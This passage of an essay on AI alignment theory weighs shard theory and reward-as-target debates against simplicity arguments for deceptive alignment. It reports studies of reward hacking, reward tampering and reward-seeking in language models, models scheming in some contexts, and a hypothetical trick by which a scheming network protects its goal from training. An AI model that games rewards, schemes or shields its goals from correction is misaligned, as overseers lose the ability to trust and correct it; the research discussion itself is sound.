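Turner drew a broader conclusion in another 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thinks reward shapes an agent but is not necessarily what the agent wants, and that researchers often confuse the two by describing reinforcement learning as producing agents that try to maximise reward. Pope makes the same point on AXRP, calling reward "the chisel that shapes those values".

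Suppose someone goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see everyone" and "the pizza place is nearby". If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought, and after enough such evenings they could come to care about reward itself. Turner claims that caring about reward is one possible result among many and needs its own explanation.

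Turner also considers a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot eventually becomes clever enough to understand the button. If past rewards have made it care about binning rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button instead of binning rubbish. It therefore has a reason not to press it, much as people who know about addiction have a reason to avoid cocaine.

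A well-trained agent will collect plenty of reward whether or not it wants reward, so the claim needs a definition of wanting it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can have only one.

Chan disagrees, arguing that training selects for reward. In a narrow set of tasks, many things coincide with reward, such as reaching a coin or moving right. As the tasks become more varied, fewer of these substitutes reliably lead to it. Agents that pursue an imperfect substitute score worse, so training should favour agents that pursue reward directly. Chan likes AI researcher Rohin Shah's comparison of "agents maximise reward" to Newton's mechanics and "reward is a chisel" to general relativity. Like Newton's mechanics, the first view is wrong in important cases but is a decent approximation most of the time.

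Turner replies that this argument would also imply that people try to maximise their genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it, but they mostly don't. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as finishing the task.

A commenter defending Turner's view under Chan's post adds an example about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft. Suppose a glitch awards a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. Training updates the system only on what it has done, and it would practically never stumble on that sequence, so training wouldn't select for using the glitch. This shows that training needn't produce an agent that gets the most reward possible. But an agent that wanted only reward would also miss the glitch if it didn't know about it, so the example is little evidence about what AlphaStar wants.

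The variety of training tasks is the stronger part of Chan's case, and Turner partly concedes it in his essay. If one network learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training strengthens each skill only on its own tasks but could strengthen any thought about earning reward on all of them. The same commenter thought it 2–5% likely that agents would end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about 60% likely that they would care about it to some extent.

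### Agents that search

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. Model-free methods adjust the network's tendencies directly, without using a model to predict the result of each action. Model-based methods make such predictions and search them for good actions.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is the standard counterexample. Like the basic chess program, it searches ahead and counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, but a neural network estimates the value of the positions where the search stops. The further the search goes, the more often it reaches the end of a game, where the true result replaces the network's estimate. With unlimited search, only true results would matter. Critics say this amounts to optimising reward, and they point out that programs of this kind will give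 up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory safer, because a bigger win brings no extra reward.

Turner replies that real searches are limited, so much of AlphaZero's skill comes from the learned estimates. The system as a whole may aim at something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning. Chess can't settle this dispute, because AlphaZero gets a reward of 1 exactly when it wins. Settling it would require an agent that could get that reward without winning.

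A second objection applies even to model-free training. In a task with two levers, only one gives a reward at any time, and the rewarded lever occasionally changes. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after the reward moves to the right. But a network with a memory that receives its past rewards as input can be trained through many of these changes. It will then pull the left lever a few times, get no reward and switch to the right, without any change to its weights. Model-free training has then produced a network that keeps track of reward and changes its behaviour to get more.

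Whether an agent pursues reward depends on the type of training algorithm, whether the agent can observe or predict its reward, and what else it could aim at.

### Language models that already know about reward

Language models often find ways to score well without doing what their developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that the term covers two behaviours. One is specification gaming, in which the model finds an unintended solution to the task as specified, as in the test-case example. The other is reward optimisation, in which the model pursues the score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it.

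Turner thinks that nearly all the known cases are specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led the language model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Specification gaming isn't always clearly distinct from editing the reward function. If a reward depends on a timer, for example, one could count the timer as part of the reward function or as something the function measures. A commenter on Turner's reply favours the second reading but accepts that some cases will be borderline.

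More recent experiments also give evidence of gaming. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that involves reward tampering. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Researchers have mostly discovered reward hacking after the fact, in leading systems that are hard to study under controlled conditions, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a well-known set of small safety puzzles into text. Exploiting a loophole shows that a model can find a high-scoring action, but not why it took that action.

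Turner has withdrawn one of the original arguments. The 2022 essay assumed that an agent early in training wouldn't be thinking about reward, so reinforcement would have no such thoughts to strengthen. This is true of the baby, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. In the small-network example, the third input may be present from the start, in which case its weight would rise along with the others.

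Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To prove this wrong, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of situations, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal. Neither behaviour would count if it came from instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

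The best direct evidence comes from researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model that wants the grader's approval and a model that wants what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling them apart therefore requires creating a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intended.

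Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained the first copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while some other authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy read the reverse. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated:

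grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second copy

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Using two copies helps rule out that the documents made the model use list comprehensions more often simply by mentioning them.

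Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the model's preferences between the other authorities stayed small and fairly flat. In one case, a late version answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and shown some apparently stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

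They also tested honesty with tasks the model could complete only by covertly breaking a rule. An earlier version chose misconduct 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version chose misconduct 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but the difference between the two conditions was much larger, so its good behaviour depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

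The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it was trained to please. A version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack had an average grader gap of 86 points, but the unmodified model already had a gap of 33 points.

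These results make it hard to argue that thoughts about reward play only a minor part in how language models learn. But they don't meet Turner's criteria, because the models earned approval through their answers and didn't tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, as a schemer would. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of related goals, such as having influence once the developers deploy the model.

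The results are also compatible with the mechanism Pope and Turner describe. A model that thinks about its grader and then earns reward should become more inclined to act on such thoughts, particularly in situations that look like tests. In their terms, the model would have a grader shard.

### What the theory leaves open

Shard theory can accommodate either result, so it needs to predict in advance which one to expect, and critics find it weakest at making such predictions. Chan could find no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. The theory also doesn't specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines the bids. The weighted sum above relies on guesses about all three.

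On AXRP, Filan asked Pope whether one shard can both suggest plans and judge them. Pope replied that having an opinion on this would be "overstepping my epistemic grounding", since no evidence favoured one framework over another. Pope preferred to discuss concrete cases. Choosing from a menu, Pope said, mostly activates quick influences tied to the senses, while philosophical reflection activates more abstract ones. Filan, who is vegan, objected that abstract principles do decide what he orders. Pope called this unusual and suggested that people may learn a preference for consistency among their beliefs, which may be right but isn't something the theory predicted.

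Pope acknowledges that the theory's successes so far are mostly explanations of things people already knew. But it does rule some things out, such as people having a general fear of tall sunflowers, because no inborn reward circuit has anything to do with sunflowers. Pope also predicts that no fundamentally better method will replace the combination of predictive learning and reinforcement in AI, and that useful AI systems won't optimise for roughly the same thing in every context. The second prediction is hard to test because "roughly the same thing" is undefined.

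An experiment on rats tests the more definite claim that values come from past rewards. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although salt had never rewarded them. Pope proposes that the genome sets up a predictor of salty tastes, which learns during the rat's life which things contain salt, and that an inborn rule makes those things attractive when the body runs short. This is plausible, but it means that some influences on behaviour don't come from past reinforcement, at least not in the simple way the juice example suggests.

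Twin studies raise a similar problem, since they find that many attitudes are partly heritable. Pope expects genes and environment to contribute about equally to most traits, and thinks genes act mainly by changing what a person finds rewarding. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which animals learn to associate events or actions with their consequences. But the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less dependent on context.

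Accounts of shard theory disagree about how much the order of training matters. One of Chan's nine theses is that an agent's final values depend strongly on the order of its experiences. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, Pope says that deep learning isn't very sensitive to order, and cites a study in which image classifiers of different designs learned their images in much the same sequence. Both claims could be true if skills are more predictable than values, but neither Chan nor Pope shows that they are.

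*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging each of the theory's claims separately, which seems sensible because their support differs greatly. The policy-gradient update is a mathematical fact about a training method, whereas the account of the infant brain is a hypothesis that has to explain the evidence from rats and twins. Chan points out that shard theory would lose a good deal of credibility if it were wrong about people, but it could still describe AI systems well, since artificial networks start out with much less built in.

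## Whether entangled values defeat the simplicity argument

A network's values are entangled with its skills if the same circuits carry both, so that one can't change without the other. In Pope and Turner's account, the baby's juice shard includes both the desire for juice and the skill of finding a pouch, and nobody could remove the desire and leave the skill intact. If a network's values are like this, it may have no separate goal whose simplicity can be measured, as the simplicity argument requires.

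Several critics have made parts of this objection. Put together, it has four steps:

1. The description lengths of the world model, the planner and the goal add up in the way Hubinger assumes only if these are separate parts.
2. Reinforcement builds values and skills in the same circuits.
3. A network with a different goal would therefore need different skills.
4. So training can't pick the simplest goal while everything else stays the same.

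Carlsmith doubts that networks with messy goal-directedness would differ only in their goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls stories about paperclip maximisers highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. Classical decision theory makes this assumption by treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. But in living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both serve survival and growth.

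That is a reasonable description of animals, but it doesn't show that a capable system has to be built the same way. The basic chess program keeps its goal on a separate line of code and plays well. The objection therefore depends on what training tends to produce, and on how much entanglement it takes to change the result of the simplicity argument's calculation.

### Whether the description lengths add up

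One can divide a network's description into two parts even if the network itself is a tangle:

total = skills + goal, given the skills

The last term counts only the extra bits needed to specify the goal, given a full description of the skills. This equation holds for both the cook and the chess program, apart from a correction that is small next to the total. Entanglement undermines the assumption that the skills take the same number of bits whatever the goal is, but the lengths still add up.

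A small difference in skills could change which network is shorter. In the invented example, the world model and planner take 2,000 bits, and the arbitrary goal is 50 bits shorter than the intended one. If the skills that go with the arbitrary goal took 3% more bits, they would add 60 bits, and the network with the intended goal would be 10 bits shorter. If they took 3% fewer, the network with the arbitrary goal would be 110 bits shorter.

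Entanglement by itself therefore doesn't favour either side, but it does make a goal's description length a poor guide to the description length of the network that pursues it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects for motives, notes that people who discuss simplicity priors have usually meant the simplicity of the goal in isolation, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it. The simplicity argument depends on the simplicity of those weights.

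### What it costs to keep a goal separate

*Orthogonality is expensive*, by the researcher Beren Millidge, gives the best-known argument that separation is inefficient. The orthogonality thesis says that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that one could build a system to pursue any given goal, from orthogonality at run time, which means that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The argument concerns only the run-time version.

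The basic chess program can be given a different goal at run time, because it plans every move from scratch and its goal is separate from its search. But planning every action takes enormous computation, so developers often use model-free methods instead. A network trained this way has the results of planning built into its habits, and those habits may be useless for any other reward.

The world model can become specialised too. If reward is the only thing that trains a network, it learns only the facts that affect its reward. An agent that collects coins might never learn to distinguish two kinds of plant, and it would then lack that information if someone later wanted it to collect plants. A fully flexible system would have to keep everything that might matter for any possible goal. Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off, and that people and deep learning systems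 both fall short of it.

Belrose and Pope quote this argument to support their claim that goal slots are inefficient. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling one from reusable, separately trained modules. That is true, but a network trained as a whole can still develop distinct parts. Evolution, for example, selected whole organisms, and they developed hearts and kidneys that surgeons can transplant.

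The extra resources a network needs to change goals at run time also weaken the simplicity argument less than they first appear to. Hubinger compares different networks that training might have produced, and none of them has to be able to change its goal. Readers of Millidge's post pointed out that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, and that a weak form of it may be enough to make dangerous goals likely.

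However, a deceptively aligned network needs some flexibility at run time, because it has to change what it is working towards once it can safely stop cooperating. A network that has the intended goal never has to make this switch. Carlsmith makes a similar point using AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts well enough to win games but is brittle in other ways, and it would have to be much more goal-directed than StarCraft requires to play well as part of a long-term plan for power. The same may be true of a chatbot that earns most of its reward through good local habits. A schemer's good habits can't be completely fixed, because it has to be ready to drop them.

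Language models may get some of this flexibility easily. Another reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that these models can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, because they learned from text by people with many different goals. The reader guessed that some of this ability would survive reinforcement learning.

Studies of language models provide some direct evidence of entanglement. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) discusses several that looked for the weights responsible for safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and found that these overlapped considerably with the weights responsible for useful behaviour. One study found that the directions in which safety training had moved the weights strengthened useful and safe behaviour equally. It found no clear sign of a set of directions that affected only safety.

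We would expect some of this overlap even in a network with a goal slot. To refuse a harmful request, a model first has to recognise that it is harmful, which requires the world model. A network with a goal slot would use the same world model for refusing and for helping. The finding about directions is better evidence for entanglement, because it concerns the changes that safety training made. But researchers may also have failed to find separate safety weights because they looked for them in the wrong way.

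### Three designs compared

If training does entangle values with skills, whether this makes a network's description shorter depends on what design replaces a planner with a single goal. The network might instead have forty rules of the form "in this situation, do that", with no planner or world model. Or it might have the design that Pope and Turner describe, in which many shards share one world model and one planner. As invented figures for comparison, suppose that each rule takes 30 bits to specify, and that there are twelve shards, each needing 15 bits to specify what it favours and when it is active.

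| Design | Calculation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forty situational rules | 40 × 30 | 1,200 |
| Planner with the arbitrary goal | 2,000 + 10 | 2,010 |
| Planner with the intended goal | 2,000 + 60 | 2,060 |
| Planner with twelve contextual bids | 2,000 + 12 × 15 | 2,180 |

The rules are 810 bits shorter than the planner with the arbitrary goal, so a strict simplicity prior would favour them by 2<sup>810</sup> to one. If forty rules were enough to do well in training, the simplicity argument itself would imply that training produces a network with no planner and no hidden goal, though more varied tasks would require more rules.

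The twelve bids rank last on simplicity. They need the same 2,000 bits of world model and planner as a single goal does, so the comparison is between 180 bits for the bids, 10 for the arbitrary goal and 60 for the intended goal. A strict simplicity prior would favour the arbitrary goal over the bids by 2<sup>170</sup> to one, or about 10<sup>51</sup> to one, and the intended goal over the bids by about 10<sup>36</sup> to one.

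Other numbers would change these odds, but it is hard to find plausible ones that put the bids ahead of the arbitrary goal. The bids would have to average less than one bit each, which isn't enough to specify anything. Replacing the descriptions with pointers to concepts in the world model doesn't help, because twelve bids need at least twelve pointers and a single goal needs only one.

The bids could be shorter than the intended goal if that goal were complicated enough. If the goal took 300 bits to specify, twelve bids that produced the same behaviour in training would be 120 bits shorter. But training would then be more likely to produce these substitutes than the intended goal, and the arbitrary goal would still be shorter than either.

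A defender of shard theory might answer that the bids do some of the planner's work. A cook who reaches for lemons by habit doesn't have to search the whole larder to fix a flat sauce. If the bids made the planner 171 bits shorter, or about 9%, the design with bids would be simpler overall. This could happen, but Pope and Turner's account gives no particular reason to expect it. Their planner has to find ways to get juice, toys and company, so it seems likely to need at least as much machinery as a planner with one goal.

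Description length alone therefore can't justify shard theory. If trained networks consist of shards around a shared planner, something else about training must favour that design. The candidates are speed, reward and path dependence.

### Speed, reward and path dependence

Planning is slow. In a chess game with 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000 positions, whereas a learned rule of thumb can pick a move at once. Carlsmith argues that pressure to perform quickly in a limited range of situations favours such heuristics, while pressure to adapt to many situations favours explicit reasoning. He calls behaviour built from brittle heuristics "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp known for its rigid routines. Since every real system has limited time and experience, he expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain sphex-ish to some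 extent.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* agrees that speed might favour a "kludge", or patchwork of motives that together earn high reward. Drives tied to particular contexts are faster than reasoning about a distant goal and may be more reliable. But a schemer could use the same fast habits nearly all the time and reason about its distant goal only occasionally. It would still have to know when to override the habits, or it would behave just like the kludge.

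The second possibility is that entangled values could affect reward. If values and skills are mixed together, a network with the wrong values might earn less reward because it does its job worse, as Bob the animal rights advocate does on the factory farm. Carlsmith also gives counterexamples. Spies work effectively for governments they despise, and some people work at hedge funds only to give the money away.

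Bob's case is also unusually favourable to the objection, because his values oppose his work. Most arbitrary goals would have nothing to do with the training tasks. A farm worker who cared only about stamps wouldn't be distracted by pity for the animals, though he might lack the enthusiasm that makes Fred quick to notice what needs doing. A network with the goal of maximising hydrogen would be more like the stamp collector than like Bob. Any penalty would come from a lack of enthusiasm, and nobody knows how much that matters in a neural network.

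Path dependence may be shard theory's best reply to the simplicity argument. Gradient descent may never find a shorter design if there is no gradual route to it. In a clean network, one small change to the goal slot would redirect the whole planner, and any benefit would show up immediately. Carlsmith thinks that turning a messy network into a schemer might require broad changes to its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. Gradient descent would not start making these changes unless the early ones already improved the score.

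*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that if trainers penalise a trick a few times early in training, an AI system may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The essay describes this kind of path dependence as somewhat plausible, and acknowledges that its way of predicting motives wouldn't be much use if path dependence were strong.

If the bias towards simplicity is weak, none of these three influences has to be very strong to outweigh it. Under the strict prior, the odds against the twelve bids are about 10<sup>51</sup> to one. If a network's prior weight were 2<sup>−K/100</sup>, the same 170 bits would make the odds about three to one, and a modest gain in speed or reward could reverse them. The entanglement objection is therefore strongest for someone who already doubts one of Hubinger's other assumptions, strong simplicity bias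 or low path dependence. Someone who accepts both can grant that shards exist early in training and still expect a simpler design to replace them.

### Whether a schemer's goal stops changing

Entanglement also affects whether a schemer can protect its goal by behaving well. The strongest version of the claim that it can is what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, on which a network's goal stops changing altogether once the network starts gaming its training. The reasoning is that the network's planner is already aimed at getting as much reward as possible, so changing its aim could only lower the score. Further training would improve only the planner and the world model.

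Carlsmith tests this with a thought experiment. An eccentric trillionaire asks a very long-lived altruist with no interest in bricks to stack them in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine connected to the altruist's brain adjusts every neuron to make what the altruist just did more likely when a stack turns out better than expected, and less likely when it turns out worse. At the end, the altruist gets billions of dollars to spend on anything.

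If the crystallization hypothesis were true, the altruist could accept safely. As long as the altruist stacked bricks as well as possible, the machine would have nothing to improve except skill. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks that after a million years the altruist would probably love the finer points of brick-stacking and feel revulsion at a badly placed brick.

The policy-gradient update suggests how this could happen. At first, the altruist may be thinking of all the good the money will do when a stack goes well, so the machine strengthens that thought too. But experienced bricklayers don't think about payday before every brick, so as habits take over, the thought comes up less often and gets less reinforcement. If training also includes weight decay, the weights behind the thought keep shrinking. At a rate of 0.1% per step, with nothing to restore them, 37% of their original size would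 be left after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the same process in AI systems, in which a schemer that never needs to do anything in training except earn reward might gradually become a system that just wants reward.

The brick-stacking case relies on intuitions about people, and a network's values could be more separable from its skills than a person's are. But the case shows that the crystallization hypothesis assumes separability, because a machine can improve the altruist's skill without changing the altruism only if the two are in different places.

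A perfectly separate goal might not stay fixed either, for a reason that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. If every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour in training, a network that aims to make paperclips gets the same reward as one that aims to make staples. Training could then turn one into the other without lowering the reward. A paperclip maximiser that foresaw this would have little reason to behave well in training. But a staple maximiser would be in the same position, so it might not behave well either. Training then wouldn't favour it, and the paperclip maximiser's goal would be safe after all. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this loop, but he guesses that a network that knew its goal would drift like this wouldn't bother to game its training.

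A schemer might also accept limited changes to its goals. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into a blue-paperclip maximiser, the new version would waste some money on paint but still make a lot of paperclips. An animal rights activist who spent decades connected to a similar machine on a factory farm might stop being moved by the animals nearby but still donate the money at the end. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be, but suspects that strong pressure to perform would make them large. In that case, the altruist would leave the desert obsessed with bricks, and a trillionaire who wanted a devoted bricklayer would have one.

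Entanglement can preserve a bad goal as well as a good one, and a sufficiently sophisticated schemer could even use it to protect its own goal. Carlsmith gives an example from Mark Xu in which a network's goal is "eat apples", which is ten characters long. Wherever the network needs some number n, it uses n × (length of the goal)/10 instead. This equals n while the goal stays the same. If training changed the goal to a phrase of a different length, calculations throughout the network would go wrong and its score would collapse, so gradient descent would tend not to change the goal. Carlsmith thinks this would be very hard for any system that wasn't wildly superhuman, since gradient descent could also remove the trick.

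### Whether goals are more than patterns of behaviour

Belrose and Pope make a more radical version of the objection. They question whether an AI system has an inner goal at all, whether simple or complicated. They reject goal realism, the view that a system has some definite goal and its behaviour follows from that goal. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that describing a system as having a goal is only a way of categorising its behaviour. On this view, the system learns many heuristics that are active in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal.

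The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests saving the principle of indifference, on which strict counting arguments rely, by applying it only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If goals explain behaviour, one could then treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours as equally likely. Counting would predict scheming without also predicting that networks overfit. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was meant to block this defence of the principle, so anyone who already rejects the principle can ignore the attack. Belrose accepts that goals will describe some AI systems well, but calls goals "somewhat useful fictions".

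Belrose and Pope's main example, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is a frog that snaps at flies. In a pond where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies. Natural selection therefore can't favour one over the other, and Fodor took this as a reason to reject the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with Alex Rosenberg, who answered that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has a goal with precise content. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. By the same reasoning, AI developers don't have to install exactly the right inner goal, and producing the right behaviour is much easier.

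The strongest reply is that two systems can behave identically in every likely situation and still differ in a way that matters later. Suppose someone moves two frogs from a pond to a laboratory and flicks small lead pellets past them. One frog snaps at the pellets and the other ignores them. Their nervous systems must already have differed in the pond, although nobody could have told the frogs apart by watching them. That difference determines which frog swallows lead, even if we don't call it a difference in goals. For a deceptively aligned network, the laboratory corresponds to the first situation in which it can safely stop cooperating. Trainers can try to imitate that situation, but a capable network may detect the imitation.

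In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. But turning the dial on a thermostat also always changes what the thermostat would do at some possible temperature, and there the dial's setting explains why the heating comes on, not the other way round. Their "possible situations" also include ones that never occur in training, so by their own definition, two networks that behave identically in training could have different goals.

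Belrose and Pope have a better argument about systems that do contain an explicit objective. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to propose N plans for an operation. A second model, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a large enough N, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit flaws in the second model, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to avoid lawsuits by any available means, including blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The second model learned which features distinguish safe plans from risky ones in past cases, and blackmail isn't among the features of a safe plan.

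The hospital example is a good reason not to assume that a network containing a search process will pursue one objective cleverly in every situation. It is a weaker reason to think such objectives are irrelevant. A hospital that never operates is still disastrous for its patients, and changing what the second model measures would change which plans the system picked, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes when the heating comes on.

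Goal reductionism therefore doesn't settle the dispute. A chess program has something like a separate setting for its goal, and a list of forty rules doesn't. Whether a trained network is more like the program or the list depends on its circuits, not on how we define "goal".

### Entangled values can still be bad values

Even if the entanglement objection succeeded completely, it would only remove one reason to expect arbitrary goals. A network's values would be tied to the skills that training rewarded, so a network trained to collect gold coins would be unlikely to end up caring about hydrogen. But the objection doesn't imply that the values would be the ones the trainers hoped for, since Fred's values are thoroughly entangled with his skills and he loves factory farming.

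*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives more realistic examples of the motives in a kludge. They are substitutes for whatever earned reward in training, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or flattering the user. Reinforcement builds habits like these, and each is tied to a real skill. If disobeying instructions sometimes scores higher than following them, training will favour motives that lead to disobedience in those cases.

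Context-dependence doesn't make a system safe either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an experimental model studied at Anthropic that tried to cheat its reward when writing code but behaved well in conversation. Someone who tested it only in conversation would have missed the cheating. The essay adds that a system could scheme for different values in different contexts. Claude 3 Opus, a language model that rarely schemes, has done so for animal welfare in some situations and to stay harmless in others, although it may care about both all the time. Some kludges might lead a system to try to take over the world if it had the opportunity, while others would lead it to behave much as it did in training.

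One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* pointed out that if values are tied to skills, the difficulty of giving a system good values depends on what developers train it to do. It would be easy to make a chatbot friendly and hard to make it power-hungry, and the reverse would be true of an agent trained to win long strategic games. Entanglement would make alignment easier for systems trained mainly to talk to people and harder for those trained mainly to carry out long-term plans.

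## Why broad competence might require a general planner

The shortest design in the earlier comparison was a list of forty situational rules, with no planner and no goal. People who expect capable agents to become coherent can reply that forty situations aren't many. Each new kind of situation adds a 30-bit rule to the list, while a planner that can work out what to do stays the same length.

| Kinds of situation | Rules alone | Planner with the arbitrary goal |
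|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 bits | 2,010 bits |
| 67 | 2,010 bits | 2,010 bits |
| 100 | 3,000 bits | 2,010 bits |

The two designs have equally long descriptions at 67 rules. At 100 rules, the planner's description is 990 bits shorter, and the gap grows with the number of situations. This argument therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions much less than Hubinger's does. If a network's prior weight were only 2<sup>−K/100</sup>, the 50 bits that an arbitrary goal saves would give odds of about 1.4 to one, but saving 990 bits would give odds of about 955 to one.

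However, the calculation favours a planner whatever it aims at. The planners with the intended goal and with twelve contextual bids are only slightly longer, so both are still much shorter than 100 rules. Pope and Turner's account already includes a planner, so the argument counts only against the more extreme view that a network consists entirely of habits.

The example also leaves out two things that favour the rules. First, rules can share parts. If they all drew on 600 bits of common machinery for recognising things like doors and prices, and each needed only 10 bits of its own, the crossover would move from 67 rules to 141. (Machinery shared that widely would start to look like a world model, so the two designs would also become harder to tell apart.) Second, planning takes time at every step, which description length doesn't measure.

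### A search that accepts many problems

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* that training will tend to produce a planner that can serve many ends. He calls this general-purpose search, meaning a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. His example is a man named Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and moderating online debates. Benito did most of these things only once and still did them decently, so he can't have relied on a separate rule for each.

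Wentworth expects the planner's target to be changeable mainly because search works by breaking problems into subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento first. A planner that accepts any destination can call itself again with Sacramento as the target, whereas one that accepts only Seattle would need separate machinery for every stage. The simplicity argument doesn't need a network that can change its goal while running, but on Wentworth's account a good planner would have much of that ability anyway, because it changes its target whenever it starts a subproblem.

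He adds that training favours compact networks, and that a few general pieces are more compact than many specialised ones. Ivan Vendrov disputes this step in the comments. Vendrov says the usual explanation of why large networks generalise is that weight decay favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. He argues that if networks like GPT-3 contained compact programs with lots of spare capacity, they should compress to a tenth or a hundredth of their parameters, but performance falls dramatically after about twofold compression. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suspects that favouring small weights is roughly equivalent to favouring short programs, and Musat's later theorem supports this for a restricted class of networks. Vendrov still became much more inclined to expect learned search, mainly because of the general methods Wentworth describes for making search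 efficient.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, gives a reason that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they couldn't have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work out a new response survive. Training can't reward an agent for handling situations that never occur in training, but when developers avoid repeating training examples, as they often do, a memorised answer is seldom useful even during training.

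### Whether shortcuts depend on the goal

No planner can examine every possible plan, so it needs heuristics to narrow the search. If good heuristics only worked for one goal, changing the goal would leave the planner without useful ones. Wentworth thinks most heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, and one of his examples is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each partial route, A* adds the distance covered so far to the straight-line distance still to go, then extends the route with the lowest total. A route that has covered 6 miles and ends 5 miles from the destination totals 11, so A* extends it before one that has covered 4 miles and ends 9 miles away, which totals 13. If someone moves the destination, the program measures straight lines to the new place and needs no further learning.

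The straight line solves an easier problem, one without walls or gaps between roads. Wentworth calls this trick relaxation, and it works for errands as well as mazes. Someone with very little free time can plan a shopping trip by first finding a free slot in the calendar and ignoring everything else, and the same first step works for a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

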